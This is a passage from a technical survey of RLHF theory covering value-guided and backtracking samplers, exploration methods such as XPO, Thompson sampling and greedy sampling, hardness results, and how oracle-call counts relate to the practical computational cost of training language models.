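In practice, developers train a second model to estimate V, the prefix value defined in the previous section, usually by regression on sampled completions. Under reward A, almost every completion of a short prefix has reward 0, so the fitted V is about 1 for both correct and incorrect prefixes and cannot guide sampling.

Even fairly accurate value estimates can fail to guide the sampler. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a problem whose 20-token case is reward B with β = 0.05. Suppose the estimated value of each prefix is the true value of the prefix one token shorter. Every estimate is then within a factor of 2 of the truth. But the estimate doesn't depend on the token under consideration, so the sampler picks tokens uniformly and reproduces the reference model. Its regret is 0.12, the same as with no guidance.

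Small errors can also accumulate. In another of their examples, a response is a string of the letters a, b and c, and the target distribution is uniform over strings without c. Suppose the estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. The sampler then picks the letter a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the target (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is about 0.08 after 20 letters and about 0.55 after 1,000.

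Rohatgi and colleagues fix this by letting the sampler delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, moves at random through the tree of partial responses. The weight for adding a token is its reference probability times the estimated value of the longer prefix, and the weight for deleting the last token is the estimated value of the current prefix. With the delayed estimates above, a bad token is detectable one step late, and VGB can then go back and remove it.

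If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and the rewards of complete responses are exact, VGB's output can be made as close to the Gibbs policy as we like. One run takes on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps for H tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. A run may end on an unfinished response, so the algorithm may have to repeat it about 8(1 + ε)H times. For reward B with the delayed estimates, the total is about 2 million steps, compared with 40,000 tokens for whole-response rejection. VGB has the advantage on longer responses. With 100 tokens and β = 0.01, rejection needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ strings, while VGB's bound is about 260 million steps.

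Regression usually can't bound the error of every estimate. If the errors are small only on average over the Gibbs policy's own responses, the step count in the theorem grows as H⁵, and the theorem guarantees only that most responses typical of the Gibbs policy keep a reasonable share of their probability. In the experiments, backtracking mostly improved the output but required more computation. On a synthetic task with delayed guidance, however, VGB found successful responses faster than the sampler that never deletes anything.

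Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analyze a more parallel method, sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses at once, repeatedly copying those with high estimated values and dropping others. They prove that without guidance for partial responses, the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of steps T. Avoiding this in general requires guidance with a small Bellman error, meaning that the estimated value of a prefix nearly equals the average estimated value of its one-step extensions under the reference model.

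If the Bellman error is of order 1/T, the computation required becomes polynomial. The error needs to shrink with T because errors multiply across steps. A relative error of 1/T at each of T steps compounds to a factor of at most e, while an error of 10% at each of 100 steps can compound to a factor of nearly 14,000. Zhu and Lu bound the computation for the basic method by a multiple of L⁶T²/δ, where L is the most the estimated value can change in one step and δ is the allowed total variation distance. A version that follows one response at a time and adds an accept-or-reject correction requires computation of about LT³, which depends only logarithmically on δ.

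### Exchanging a learner for a sampler

A weaker assumption about learning can require a stronger one about sampling. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, study a problem where a learner sees random members of an unknown set of n-bit strings, such as valid programs, and must produce a sampler that is nearly uniform on that set. The set belongs to a known class. An earlier method by De, Diakonikolas and Servedio solves the problem with three oracles:

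- An online learner for the class.
- An oracle that approximately samples from any set in the class and counts its members.
- A learner that works from averages over the data instead of individual examples.

Kalavasis and colleagues replace the online learner with an offline solver, which takes a complete list of labelled strings and returns a set from the class that fits the labels. But the second oracle must then handle intersections of up to about n sets.

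The algorithm first calls the solver to find a set that contains all the examples, but this set may be vastly larger than the true one. The algorithm then samples from this set and labels the samples as negative examples, since nearly all of them lie outside the true set. It calls the solver again and intersects the new set with the old one. Each round at least halves the number of strings in the intersection, so about n rounds are enough to bring it within a polynomial factor of the true set's size. The learner that uses averages then helps to remove most of the remaining wrong strings.

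Sampling from an intersection of sets can be much harder than sampling from each set. Suppose each set contains the strings that satisfy one clause, such as "bit 1 is 1, or bit 2 is 0, or bit 5 is 1". We can sample from such a set by drawing random strings until one satisfies the clause, since seven out of eight do. But an intersection of these sets is the set of solutions to a logical formula, so an oracle that samples from every such intersection would solve satisfiability.

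Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the stronger sampler is necessary in general. Under a cryptographic assumption about digital signatures, some class has an efficient offline solver, exact sampling and counting for each single set, and an efficient learner from averages, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to sample from it. Oracles that each pass the polynomial-time test can therefore be insufficient even when combined. An efficient online learner isn't always necessary, though, because another class allows efficient learning to sample even though it has no such learner if one-way functions exist.

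The number of sets to intersect depends on how much the solver relies on negative examples. If the solver works equally well when only a fraction p of the negative examples remain, intersecting about n/log(1/p) sets is enough. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.001, that is about 145 sets, ignoring constants.

These theorems don't involve rewards, comparisons or a KL penalty, so they don't establish the same trade-off for RLHF. However, Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, has a similar pattern in that it makes the fitting step easier but can make sampling harder.

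## Can exploration bonuses, randomization or greedy sampling avoid the hard search?

Exploration bonuses, randomization and greedy sampling all avoid the optimistic search over reward functions. However, bonuses need an exact minimizer for a non-convex loss, randomization needs a way to draw random reward functions, and greedy sampling may need exponentially many labels when β is small. For linear rewards, randomization has the strongest case because it needs only a convex fit and a solver that maximizes one reward function at a time.

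As the section on confidence sets showed, optimistic search can require solving maximum cut even when each reward function is easy to maximize on its own. We therefore first check whether a learner can skip exploration.

### Waiting for a good response to turn up

Online DPO avoids the hard search because it samples both responses from its latest policy. Suppose there are only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model returns the good one with probability e^(−1/(2β)). At β = 0.05, that is about one draw in 22,000. The Gibbs policy returns the good response more than 99.99% of the time, and the reference model falls about 0.5 short of the best KL-regularized value.

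A comparison of the bad response with itself has a DPO loss of log 2 under every policy, so its label carries no information. A learner that stays at the reference model until it sees an informative label needs about 11,000 labels on average at β = 0.05, and about 3 × 10²¹ at β = 0.01.

Xie and colleagues prove a general version. For every β below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem in which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds has a value at least 1/8 below the best. The bound is weak for moderate β (about 6 rounds at β = 0.05) but reaches about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. The same conclusion holds for offline DPO and for versions that collect labels in large batches.

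### A bonus inside the DPO loss

XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, makes two changes to online DPO. It draws the second response ỹ from the reference model, because drawing both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring even when the reference model has good coverage. It then chooses the policy in the class Π that minimizes

α · Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ) + DPO loss,

where the sum covers the reference responses from all rounds so far.

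The DPO loss favors policies whose implied rewards explain the labels. XPO's other term, weighted by α, favors policies that give little probability to responses the reference model has already produced. This term is optimistic because, for a Gibbs policy π_r, it favors reward functions r with a large β log Z(x) − r(x,ỹ), the best value achievable under r minus the reward of a reference response ỹ. RPO, the pessimistic method from the section on confidence sets, adds a term of the same form with the opposite sign.

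In the two-response example, the first round almost certainly compares the bad response with itself. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy, so the bonus alone determines which policy XPO chooses. If Π contains the Gibbs policies for all reward gaps between −1 and 1, XPO chooses the one for a gap of 1, which almost always returns the good response, and so tries that response in the second round. If that response had been the worse of the two, later labels would have corrected the mistake.

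The label guarantee assumes that Π contains the optimal policy and that |log(π/π_ref)| is at most V/β for every policy in Π. With rewards between 0 and R, XPO comes within ε of the best value after a number of labels of order

C_Π · (V + R)² · e^(4R) · log|Π| / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. Here C_Π is the *coverability* of the class. It is the smallest number C for which some single distribution gives every response at least 1/C times the probability that any policy in Π gives it. The best such distribution may be very different from the reference model, which is why the bound doesn't contain e^(1/β).

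With two responses, C_Π is at most 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for ε = 0.1 is about 44,000 labels. This is worse than waiting at β = 0.05, but the bound stays the same at β = 0.01, where waiting is infeasible.

Coverability depends heavily on the policy class. In the twenty-token problem with one Gibbs policy for each possible hidden string, C_Π is about a million because each policy concentrates on a different string, and a learner can do little except try them. For reward B, with a weight between −0.05 and 0.05 on each token, C_Π is about 1,994. This overstates the difficulty of learning 20 weights, and the version of the bound for linear rewards grows with d² instead.

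All of this assumes an exact minimizer. Gradient descent can run on the XPO loss, which Xie and colleagues call a one-line change to DPO, but the added bonus can make the loss harder to minimize. For linear rewards, the DPO loss is convex in the weights θ, while the bonus contains −α log Z, which is concave. Suppose there are two responses with features 1 and −1, and the reference model has returned each once. The bonus is then −2α log cosh(θ/β) plus a constant. It peaks at θ = 0 and falls in both directions, so descent on the bonus alone moves θ away from 0 on whichever side it starts. Xie and colleagues note that the whole loss becomes convex when β is at least of the order of R. They expect it to get harder to minimize as β shrinks, and they designed XPO for small β.

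### Exploring with policies from the class is hard

For Gibbs policies of linear rewards, also called linear softmax policies, Foster and colleagues show that changing the loss, for example by designing a better exploration bonus, cannot avoid the hard search in general. They call an algorithm *proper* if every response it sends for scoring is a fresh draw from some policy π_θ in the class. Any method that chooses its next policy by minimizing a loss over the class and then samples from that policy, as online DPO and XPO do, is proper whatever the loss.

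Their Theorem 4.1 assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no randomized algorithm solves every satisfiability problem in much less than exponential time. Under this assumption, no proper algorithm can meet both of these limits on every problem:

- The number of labels is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.
- The running time and the number of sampling calls are polynomial in d, e^(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

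The second limit allows even time exponential in 1/β. The theorem holds even if the algorithm has the strong sampling oracle and there is only one prompt.

The proof is a reduction from Max-k-DNF. An instance is a list of clauses, each specifying values for up to k yes-or-no variables, and the task is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Foster and colleagues turn each clause into a response and encode the best assignment in the true weights θ⋆. They also add a null response, whose features are all zero, so it reveals nothing about θ⋆. The reference model nearly always returns this null response, and so does a policy π_θ unless θ corresponds to an assignment that satisfies a large share of the clauses.

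A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose each clause has 20 variables, and each variable adds 1/20 to the reward if its value is right and subtracts 1/20 if it is wrong. Let β = 0.05, and let the reference model return a clause once in about 66 million draws. If θ is an assignment that satisfies every clause, π_θ returns a clause 88% of the time. If θ is a random assignment, it does so about once in 11,000 draws. A learner with few labels must therefore find a good assignment before it can get useful labels, and we assumed that finding such an assignment is hard.

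The theorem restricts only how the algorithm explores, so allowing a more complicated final policy doesn't help. Filtering responses does help. SpannerSampling can draw many responses and request scores only for the informative ones, which makes it improper and puts it outside the theorem. Properness is also relative to the policy class, so a larger class might contain policies that explore better. The theorem also excludes algorithms whose label count grows exponentially in 1/β, which matters for greedy sampling below.

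The theorem also doesn't describe typical data. In a preliminary experiment by Xie and colleagues, XPO matched other DPO variants with significantly fewer labels. This supports using gradient descent in place of the exact minimizer on that task, but it doesn't show how close gradient descent came to the minimum.

### One random reward function

Thompson sampling replaces the search for the most favorable reward function with a random draw. The learner maintains a posterior distribution over reward functions, in which each function's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the labels under that function. In each round it draws one function from the posterior, follows the best policy for that function and collects a new label. Where the data are uninformative, the draws vary widely, so some rate an unfamiliar response highly enough that the learner tries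 it.

For linear rewards, an even simpler method is to compute the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ and add Gaussian noise, with more noise in directions that the data cover poorly. In the one-feature example from the section on confidence sets, θ̂ = 0.1 and the optimistic learner had to compare two local maxima. The randomized learner instead picks the first response if the noisy weight is positive and the second otherwise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, it picks the first response 63% of the time.

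Randomization saves more computation in the twenty-token problem with one weight per token. If θ̂ = 0, the optimistic learner may have to solve maximum cut. The randomized learner draws 20 weights and sets each token to 1 if its weight is positive. This string usually doesn't have the most uncertain reward, but the proofs only need the random reward function to be optimistic with some constant probability. That requires noise about √d times wider than the confidence set.

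Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, prove that randomization avoids the hard search in linear Markov decision processes, where the reward of an action and the probabilities of the next state are both linear in d known features. Their algorithm perturbs the reward fit, then works backward from the last step, fitting and perturbing the value of each action. This backward calculation can handle a noisy linear reward because it is still a sum of rewards for single steps. An optimistic bonus depends on the length of the policy's average feature vector, and that length isn't a sum of single-step rewards. With Bradley-Terry labels and a finite list of actions, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs no oracle.

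With randomization, deciding when to request a label also takes little computation. Wang, Liu and Jin's method searches a confidence set for the two reward functions that disagree most. Wu and Sun instead draw pairs of random reward functions, average their disagreement about the two responses, and request a label only if the average exceeds a threshold. For Gaussian noise with scale s, this average is about 1.13·s·√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where z is the difference between the responses' feature vectors and Σ summarizes the earlier labelled pairs. SpannerSampling's test uses the same square root.

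The threshold sets the tradeoff between labels and regret. If regret grows as T^(1−b) for some b up to 1/2, the number of labels grows as T^(2b), and no algorithm can achieve a tradeoff with better dependence on T. Ignoring all other factors, b = 1/4 and a million rounds give about 1,000 labels and a regret of about 32,000.

Those other factors are enormous. One term in the regret bound grows as d^(17/2). If we treat a whole response as one action under reward B, the bound guarantees nothing for about the first two trillion rounds. The bound is even weaker if we treat tokens as actions, because d must then be at least 524,288, the number of prefixes of nineteen tokens.

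*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) drops the restriction on how states change but keeps linear rewards. Each round of its algorithm fits θ̂ by logistic regression, adds noise to it, and calls a reinforcement-learning oracle that returns a nearly optimal policy for the noisy reward. Regret after T rounds is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the conversion factor from the section on maximum likelihood. For d = 20 and reward gaps of at most 1, average regret per round falls below 0.1 after about four million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

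This improves on optimism, but it moves some of the difficulty into the reinforcement-learning oracle, which must accept any weight vector. Without a KL penalty, finding the response with the highest noisy reward requires the action-optimization oracle from the section on least squares, whose problem is easy for some features and NP-hard for others. By contrast, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that maximizing the usual exploration bonuses is intractable even when there are few enough states to list.

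These results don't contradict Theorem 4.1. Neither algorithm has a KL penalty, and noisy weights can lie outside the class to which the theorem restricts proper algorithms.

### When the random draw is the hard part

For general reward classes there is no simple noise to add, so the learner needs true posterior draws. Wu and Sun also give an algorithm that uses such draws. Its regret grows as √T, multiplied by κ and by complexity measures of the reward class and the class of possible environments. They identify computing the posterior as the bottleneck. The guarantee is also weaker, because it holds only on average over problems drawn from the prior.

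Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove a √T bound for an algorithm that keeps a posterior over value functions. They describe Thompson sampling as more tractable than methods based on confidence sets. This is fair for linear rewards, because with a Gaussian prior and Bradley-Terry labels the log posterior density is concave, so the posterior can be sampled in polynomial time.

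It is doubtful that posterior sampling can be done efficiently for neural networks. The posterior has the same form as a Gibbs policy, with reward functions in place of responses, so normalizing it means summing over the whole class of reward functions. A posterior sampler is also at least as strong as a fitting oracle. If the true function comes from the prior, a posterior draw has the same distribution as the true function given the data, so with enough data it predicts new labels well. An efficient sampler would therefore be an efficient learner, which cryptographic assumptions rule out for some small networks.

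Practitioners approximate the posterior by bootstrapping, which refits the model to several random resamplings of the data and picks one of the fits. Wu and Sun note that this method has been competitive on standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks. Bootstrapping replaces one call to a posterior sampler with several calls to an ordinary fitting oracle, but the theorems don't cover this substitution.

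### Trusting the plain fit

Greedy sampling adds neither a bonus nor noise. Wu and colleagues' algorithm is the loop from the first section, which samples from the Gibbs policy for the plain maximum-likelihood fit.

This works because a Gibbs policy gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce. If rewards lie in [0,1], exp(r/β) and Z both lie between 1 and e^(1/β), so every Gibbs policy gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference model. The probabilities that two Gibbs policies give the same response therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). Without the KL penalty, no such bound exists, because the best policy for a fitted reward may always return the same response.

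Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, turn this property into a short proof:

1. In any round, the regret is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the fitted reward, where the average is over responses from a Gibbs policy for a mixture of the fitted and true rewards. The error enters squared because the objective is flat near its maximum.
2. The fit's total squared error over all earlier policies is at most of order log(NT/δ), for N candidate functions. After t rounds, its average is therefore about log(NT/δ)/t.
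3. Moving from the earlier policies to the one in step 1 multiplies this average by at most e^(2/β).
4. Adding 1/t over all rounds gives about log T.

The total regret is therefore of order

(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The same bound holds for Bradley-Terry labels. An earlier bound by Wu and colleagues is similar but also proportional to the eluder dimension, which can be very large for rich classes. The new proof replaces this dimension with log T. Both results improve on the usual √T growth, as long as β is not small.

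The factor (1/β)·e^(2/β) is about 7 at β = 1, about 109 at β = 0.5 and about 5 × 10¹⁸ at β = 0.05. Greedy sampling can't avoid some exponential growth in 1/β. In the two-response example, the fit may give both responses equal rewards until the good one appears, so greedy sampling waits as long as online DPO does. With linear rewards and the strong sampling oracle, greedy sampling is proper and each round takes polynomial time. Under the assumption of Theorem 4.1, greedy sampling's label count therefore can't be polynomial in 1/β on every problem.

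Optimism has a regret bound of order (1/β) · d · log(NT/δ), where d is now the eluder dimension. Greedy sampling has the better bound when e^(2/β) · log T is below d. For d = 4,000 and T = one million rounds, β must be above about 0.35.

Small simulations broadly agree. Wang, Hong and Wang compared greedy sampling with optimism using three contexts, three actions and five candidate functions. Greedy sampling had much lower regret for large and moderate β, while optimism had lower regret once β was small enough. Wu and colleagues found almost the same regret growth for both methods in a linear problem with six actions and β = 1, with greedy sampling slightly worse. Computing the bonus takes almost no time in problems this small, so the simulations provide little evidence of how much computation greedy sampling saves.

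The plain fit also suffices for a fixed dataset. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, Wu and colleagues need at most

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons. For a trillion candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 37,000 at β = 1, about 545,000 at β = 0.5 and more than 10²² at β = 0.05. It needs no max-min search over a confidence set. The four-action problem in which plain maximum likelihood never succeeds is no counterexample, because its objective has no KL penalty.

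Two oracles remain, the likelihood fit and a sampler for the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward. If we know the highest fitted reward, we can implement the sampler by rejection sampling, with at most e^(1/β) draws from the reference model on average. That bound is about 17 draws at β = 0.35 but 485 million at β = 0.05. So sampling takes little computation in the range of β where greedy sampling needs few labels. In that range, however, the policy can't differ much from the reference model. At β = 0.35, it can make no response more than about 17 times as likely as the reference model does.

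For general preferences, the learner instead needs a Nash equilibrium for the fitted preference function. The equilibrium policy weights each response by its reference probability times exp(p/β), where p is the response's chance of beating that same policy. The policy appears on both sides of this equation, so the oracle has to solve for it, and drawing more reference responses isn't enough. The regret bound grows with e^(3/β) instead of e^(2/β).

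### When no candidate is exactly right

These guarantees for greedy sampling assume realizability. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study what happens without it, though for an optimistic algorithm that observes numerical rewards. If the best candidate function is off by at most ζ on every response, the regret is of order

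(1/β) · [d · log(NT/δ) + Tζ²].

An error of ζ adds about ζ²/β to the regret per round. For β = 0.05, that is 0.002 if ζ = 0.01 and 0.05 if ζ = 0.05. For SquareCB, from the section on least squares, the added regret is proportional to ζ times the square root of the number of actions. The KL penalty therefore helps when ζ is small compared with β.

The algorithm still needs a least-squares oracle and a routine that computes the uncertainty bonus. Greedy sampling was meant to remove that routine. The algorithm also takes ζ as an input, although Hong and colleagues suggest trying a range of guesses when ζ is unknown. They leave preference labels to future work.

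Misspecification would probably increase regret more for greedy sampling than for the optimistic algorithm. Step 3 of the proof above would multiply the misspecification error by e^(2/β) as well, adding regret of order e^(2/β)·ζ²/β per round. At β = 0.5 and ζ = 0.05, this is about 0.27, compared with 0.005 for the optimistic algorithm. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true gap may be smaller.

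### The routes side by side

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors in T and δ. The randomized and greedy methods use one label per round, so their label bound is the number of rounds after which average regret falls below ε.

| Route | Oracle removed | Oracle kept | Label bound | Known hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus (XPO) | Search over a confidence set | Exact minimizer of a non-convex loss; sampler for the current policy | C_Π · log\|Π\|/ε², times a factor exponential in the reward range | Under the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time implementation for linear softmax policies |
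| Randomized fit, linear rewards | Optimistic search | Convex likelihood fit; reward maximizer for any weights | κd³/ε² | Reward maximization is NP-hard for some features, such as all pairs of tokens |
| Posterior sampling, general rewards | Optimistic search | Posterior sampler; policy optimizer | κ² times the squared complexity of the reward class, divided by ε²; holds on average over the prior | At least as hard as fitting, so hard for some small networks under cryptographic assumptions |
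| Greedy sampling | Optimistic or pessimistic search, and the bonus | Likelihood fit; sampler for the fitted Gibbs policy | e^(2/β) · log N/(βε) | For linear softmax policies, labels can't be polynomial in 1/β on every problem, under the same hypothesis as for XPO |

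## Does a count of oracle calls predict practical cost?

A count of oracle calls predicts practical cost only if the calls take similar amounts of work. One call to a likelihood oracle can read a thousand times as much data as another call to the same oracle, and the accuracy required of each call can matter much more than the number of calls. When developers train language models on freshly generated responses, generating them takes most of the time, so counting only fits or policy updates leaves out the slowest step.

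### What one call can hide

The time one call takes depends on at least five things that the count ignores:

- **Data.** A solver may read ten examples on each pass or ten million.
- **Accuracy.** An iterative solver needs more passes to get closer to the optimum, and it has to get closer when reward gaps, and therefore κ, are large.
- **Starting point.** Updating the previous fit can take much less work than fitting from scratch.
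- **Generation.** A policy-optimization call that runs PPO generates many responses internally, while a DPO fit on a fixed dataset generates none.
- **Order.** Independent calls can run at the same time on different machines, but a call that needs the previous call's answer has to wait.

### Refitting after every comparison

Suppose a learner collects 10,000 comparisons one at a time and refits its reward model on all the data after each one. It makes 10,000 calls, the first reading one comparison per pass and the last reading 10,000, for a total of 50,005,000 comparisons per pass. If the learner refits only when the number of comparisons reaches a power of two, it makes 14 calls and reads a total of 16,383 comparisons per pass. Here, making fewer calls reduces the work by a factor of about 3,000.

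The learner loses little accuracy by waiting to refit. Its current model is always fitted to more than half of the labels so far, so an error that shrinks as 1/√n is at most about 1.4 times as large as with constant refitting. The last 1,808 comparisons stay unused unless the learner adds a fifteenth call at the end, which raises the total to 26,383.

But a learner can also make 10,000 small updates and read each comparison only once, as the method of Li and colleagues does for linear rewards. An earlier method also made one update per comparison, but each update had no closed formula and took about log T steps. Li and colleagues approximate the loss on the newest comparison, which gives the update a closed formula. If the learner chooses its own queries, memory use no longer grows with T, and the bound on the policy's shortfall has the same order as with full refitting.

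Li and colleagues report only how running time grows with the number of comparisons, but the update also maintains a matrix with one row and one column per feature. With 4,000 features, it has 16 million entries, while an ordinary gradient step takes only about 8,000 multiplications per comparison. The table assumes nine passes per refit, roughly the natural logarithm of 10,000, and ignores constants.

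| Method | Calls or updates | Comparisons read per pass | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit after every comparison | 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 4 × 10¹² |
| Refit at powers of two | 14 | 16,383 | 10⁹ |
| One update per comparison | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹¹ |

The first and third methods make the same number of oracle calls, but the first does over 20 times as much arithmetic. The third reads the fewest comparisons but does over 100 times as much arithmetic as the second. With 20 features instead of 4,000, the updates would take the least arithmetic of the three.

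### Twenty calls that need extreme accuracy

Huang and colleagues compare three reinforcement-learning oracles by the number of supervised-learning calls and the accuracy required. They study a low-rank Markov decision process, where the probability of moving from one state to another is an inner product between d features of the current state and action and d features of the next state. Each episode has H steps.

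**Policy evaluation** predicts how much reward a given policy will go on to collect after each action. The solver picks a random step, state and action, simulates the policy to the end of the episode, and fits the total reward by least squares, which is a convex problem. It needs one call, with an excess squared error of about ε²/H, to be accurate to within ε on average.

**Planning** predicts the same quantity for the best possible policy. The solver works backward from the last step, and at each step it fits the value of the best next action, using the fit it has just made. This takes H calls, but choosing the action with the highest fitted value tends to select errors in the fit. With |A| actions, an average error at one step can become |A|·C times as large at the step before, where C ≥ 1 measures how well the data cover the next states. Over H steps the errors can grow by about (|A|C)^H,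 so each call needs an excess squared error of about ε²(|A|C)^(−2H).

**Constrained planning** searches for the environment model with the highest predicted reward among those that fit the data. This is much like the optimistic search over reward functions in RLHF. The best-known method lays a grid over the models' parameters and plans for every grid point that fits. The number of calls is exponential in d², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A simple case with d = 10 has 200 parameters, so even ten values for each would give 10²⁰⁰ grid points.

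With two actions, 20 steps and the best possible coverage (C = 1), the accuracy factor for planning is 2^(−40), or about 9 × 10^(−13). For ε = 0.1, each of the 20 planning calls can have an excess squared error of at most 9 × 10^(−15), while the single call for policy evaluation can have up to 5 × 10^(−4). In a regression with 10 features, the excess squared error shrinks roughly as 10/n, where n is the number of examples, so policy evaluation would need about 20,000 simulated examples and each planning call about 10¹⁵. The typical prediction error in a planning call would have to be about one ten-millionth, and the 16-bit numbers common in neural-network training cannot represent differences that small between values near 1.

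These are upper bounds. Huang and colleagues stress that better reductions may exist for planning and constrained planning, and that lower bounds remain open. But the twenty-token problem shows that backward planning sometimes needs very accurate fits. Under reward A, only one hidden string earns anything, so with one token left to choose, only one of the 524,288 possible prefixes has a value of 1. If the training prefixes at each step are uniformly random, a fit that predicts 0 for all of them has a squared error of about 0.000002. Every earlier step then inherits the value 0, and the right first token gets the same value as the wrong one. Backward planning can therefore fail completely unless the error is below about 2^(−19), though this doesn't show that it has to be as small as 2^(−40).

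More calls can mean less work if each call is easier. Huang and colleagues' own algorithm uses only a version of policy evaluation that caps the predicted values. With two actions and 20 steps, it makes up to 190 regression calls to build each new policy. For a final error of 0.1 and C = 1, each call may have a squared error of about 10^(−9), some 100,000 times more than in the planning example. If the data needed are inversely proportional to the allowed error, the 190 calls together need about 11,000 times less data than the 20 planning calls. (The comparison is rough, since the 0.1 refers to the trained policy in one case and to a single planning answer in the other.)

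This algorithm also needs good coverage, but here C compares the states the optimal policy visits with the states in the data. Under reward A with uniformly random prefixes, C is 524,288. The allowed error falls to about 4 × 10^(−21), while the count stays at 190 calls per policy.

### Eighty calls to two strong oracles

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* reduces the number of calls much further. One of its two oracles estimates a model of the environment from a finished dataset, and the other finds the best policy for an objective based on that model. Many earlier algorithms call both oracles in every round, but this one calls each about H log log T times over T episodes if T is known in advance.

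The algorithm divides training into a few epochs of rapidly increasing length, and each epoch into H segments, one for each step of an episode. It calls the policy oracle once at the start of each segment. At the end, it fits a model to that segment's data and keeps only the part that describes one step. For 20-step episodes and T = 20 million, the schedule has four epochs, so the algorithm calls each oracle 80 times instead of 20 million.

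The algorithm does reduce the work of estimation, because it uses each episode in exactly one fit. It also keeps its policy fixed for a whole segment, which is over 640,000 episodes in the last epoch. A developer could run all of these episodes in parallel, which would be impossible if the policy changed after each one.

The policy oracle does much more per call. It maximizes the estimated reward plus a term that rewards visiting every state and action, and it returns a random mixture of policies. With S states and A actions, the mixture may need up to SA + 2 policies, or about 2.1 million if the states are the prefixes in the twenty-token problem. The answer to a single call can therefore grow with S and A, even though the number of calls doesn't. When the states can be listed, the objective is a structured convex problem that interior-point methods can solve, but with a million states this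 takes a lot of computation.

The regret bound also has such large constants that, with two states, two actions and two steps, it guarantees nothing until the last epochs contain more than 10²⁶ episodes. An extension to linear problems with infinitely many states makes equally few calls, but its regret grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T. The constants are probably very pessimistic, but a small call count doesn't help if the algorithm needs far more data.

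Reducing the number of calls has diminishing returns. The same schedule, applied to the 10,000 comparisons above, would refit after 200, 2,000 and 10,000 comparisons. These 3 calls would read 12,200 comparisons per pass, compared with 26,383 for the 15 calls needed to refit at powers of two and once more at the end. Making one-fifth as many calls therefore reduces the number of comparisons read by only about half.

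### Where the time goes

A step of reinforcement learning on a language model has three stages. The model generates responses to a batch of prompts, something scores the responses, and an optimizer updates the model's weights. Systems papers call the first stage the rollout.

*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed these stages for a model with 14 billion parameters on 32 graphics processors (GPUs). In the task closest to RLHF, where a second language model was the judge, generation took 71% of the time, scoring 7% and the weight update 22%. The shares were similar for mathematics and coding. Speeding up the weight update could therefore save at most 22% of the time per step. The judge was already trained, so these figures exclude the time needed to fit a reward model.

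Generation also dominates in other measurements, but its share varies. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% to 91% with a response limit of 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with a limit of 32,000 or more. Most of these runs trained models to reason at length, so the share may be lower for short chat answers.

One sampling call can also take much longer than another. In *EfficientRollout*'s measurements of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, half of the responses in a batch finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. The optimizer usually waits for the whole batch, so that one response determined how long sampling took, while most of the hardware sat idle.

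Gao and colleagues shorten this wait by reordering the work. Their system starts 25% more prompts than it needs and 25% more responses per prompt, keeps the ones that finish first, and saves the slow prompts for an occasional separate batch. In most steps it starts up to 56% more responses than it uses. This change alone made training about 1.5 times as fast, and the full system was 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast as a standard one, with nearly the same accuracy curves. Someone who predicted training time from the number of sampling calls would wrongly expect the faster method to be slower.

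Some systems avoid the wait by training on responses from a slightly older version of the model, but Gao and colleagues warn that this often reduces accuracy. A theorem that allows the policy to stay fixed for a long segment is useful here, because it already assumes that the data come from an older policy. Algorithms that need a new policy after every label have to wait for each update. Among samplers, rejection sampling can draw all its candidates at once, whereas each run of VGB, the backtracking sampler described earlier, has to take its steps one after another.

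### Fewer labels, more responses

Two experiments from 2026 show how the label count can fall without a similar fall in computation. In the first, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on simulated human choices. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their algorithm matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. They also project that a million labels would match a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

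For each prompt, the algorithm generates 16 responses and uses 100 small reward networks to predict which response would win in each pair. It then asks the simulated labeller to compare the pair for which the networks' predictions differ most. It updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, and each update also uses 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts. That makes 32 responses per label, or about 640,000 for 20,000 labels. The offline method generates two responses per label for the comparison and two more when it trains the policy, or about 800,000 for 200,000 labels. So the algorithm uses a tenth as many labels as the offline method but generates only about 20% fewer responses. The main results plot performance against the number of labels, not computing time.

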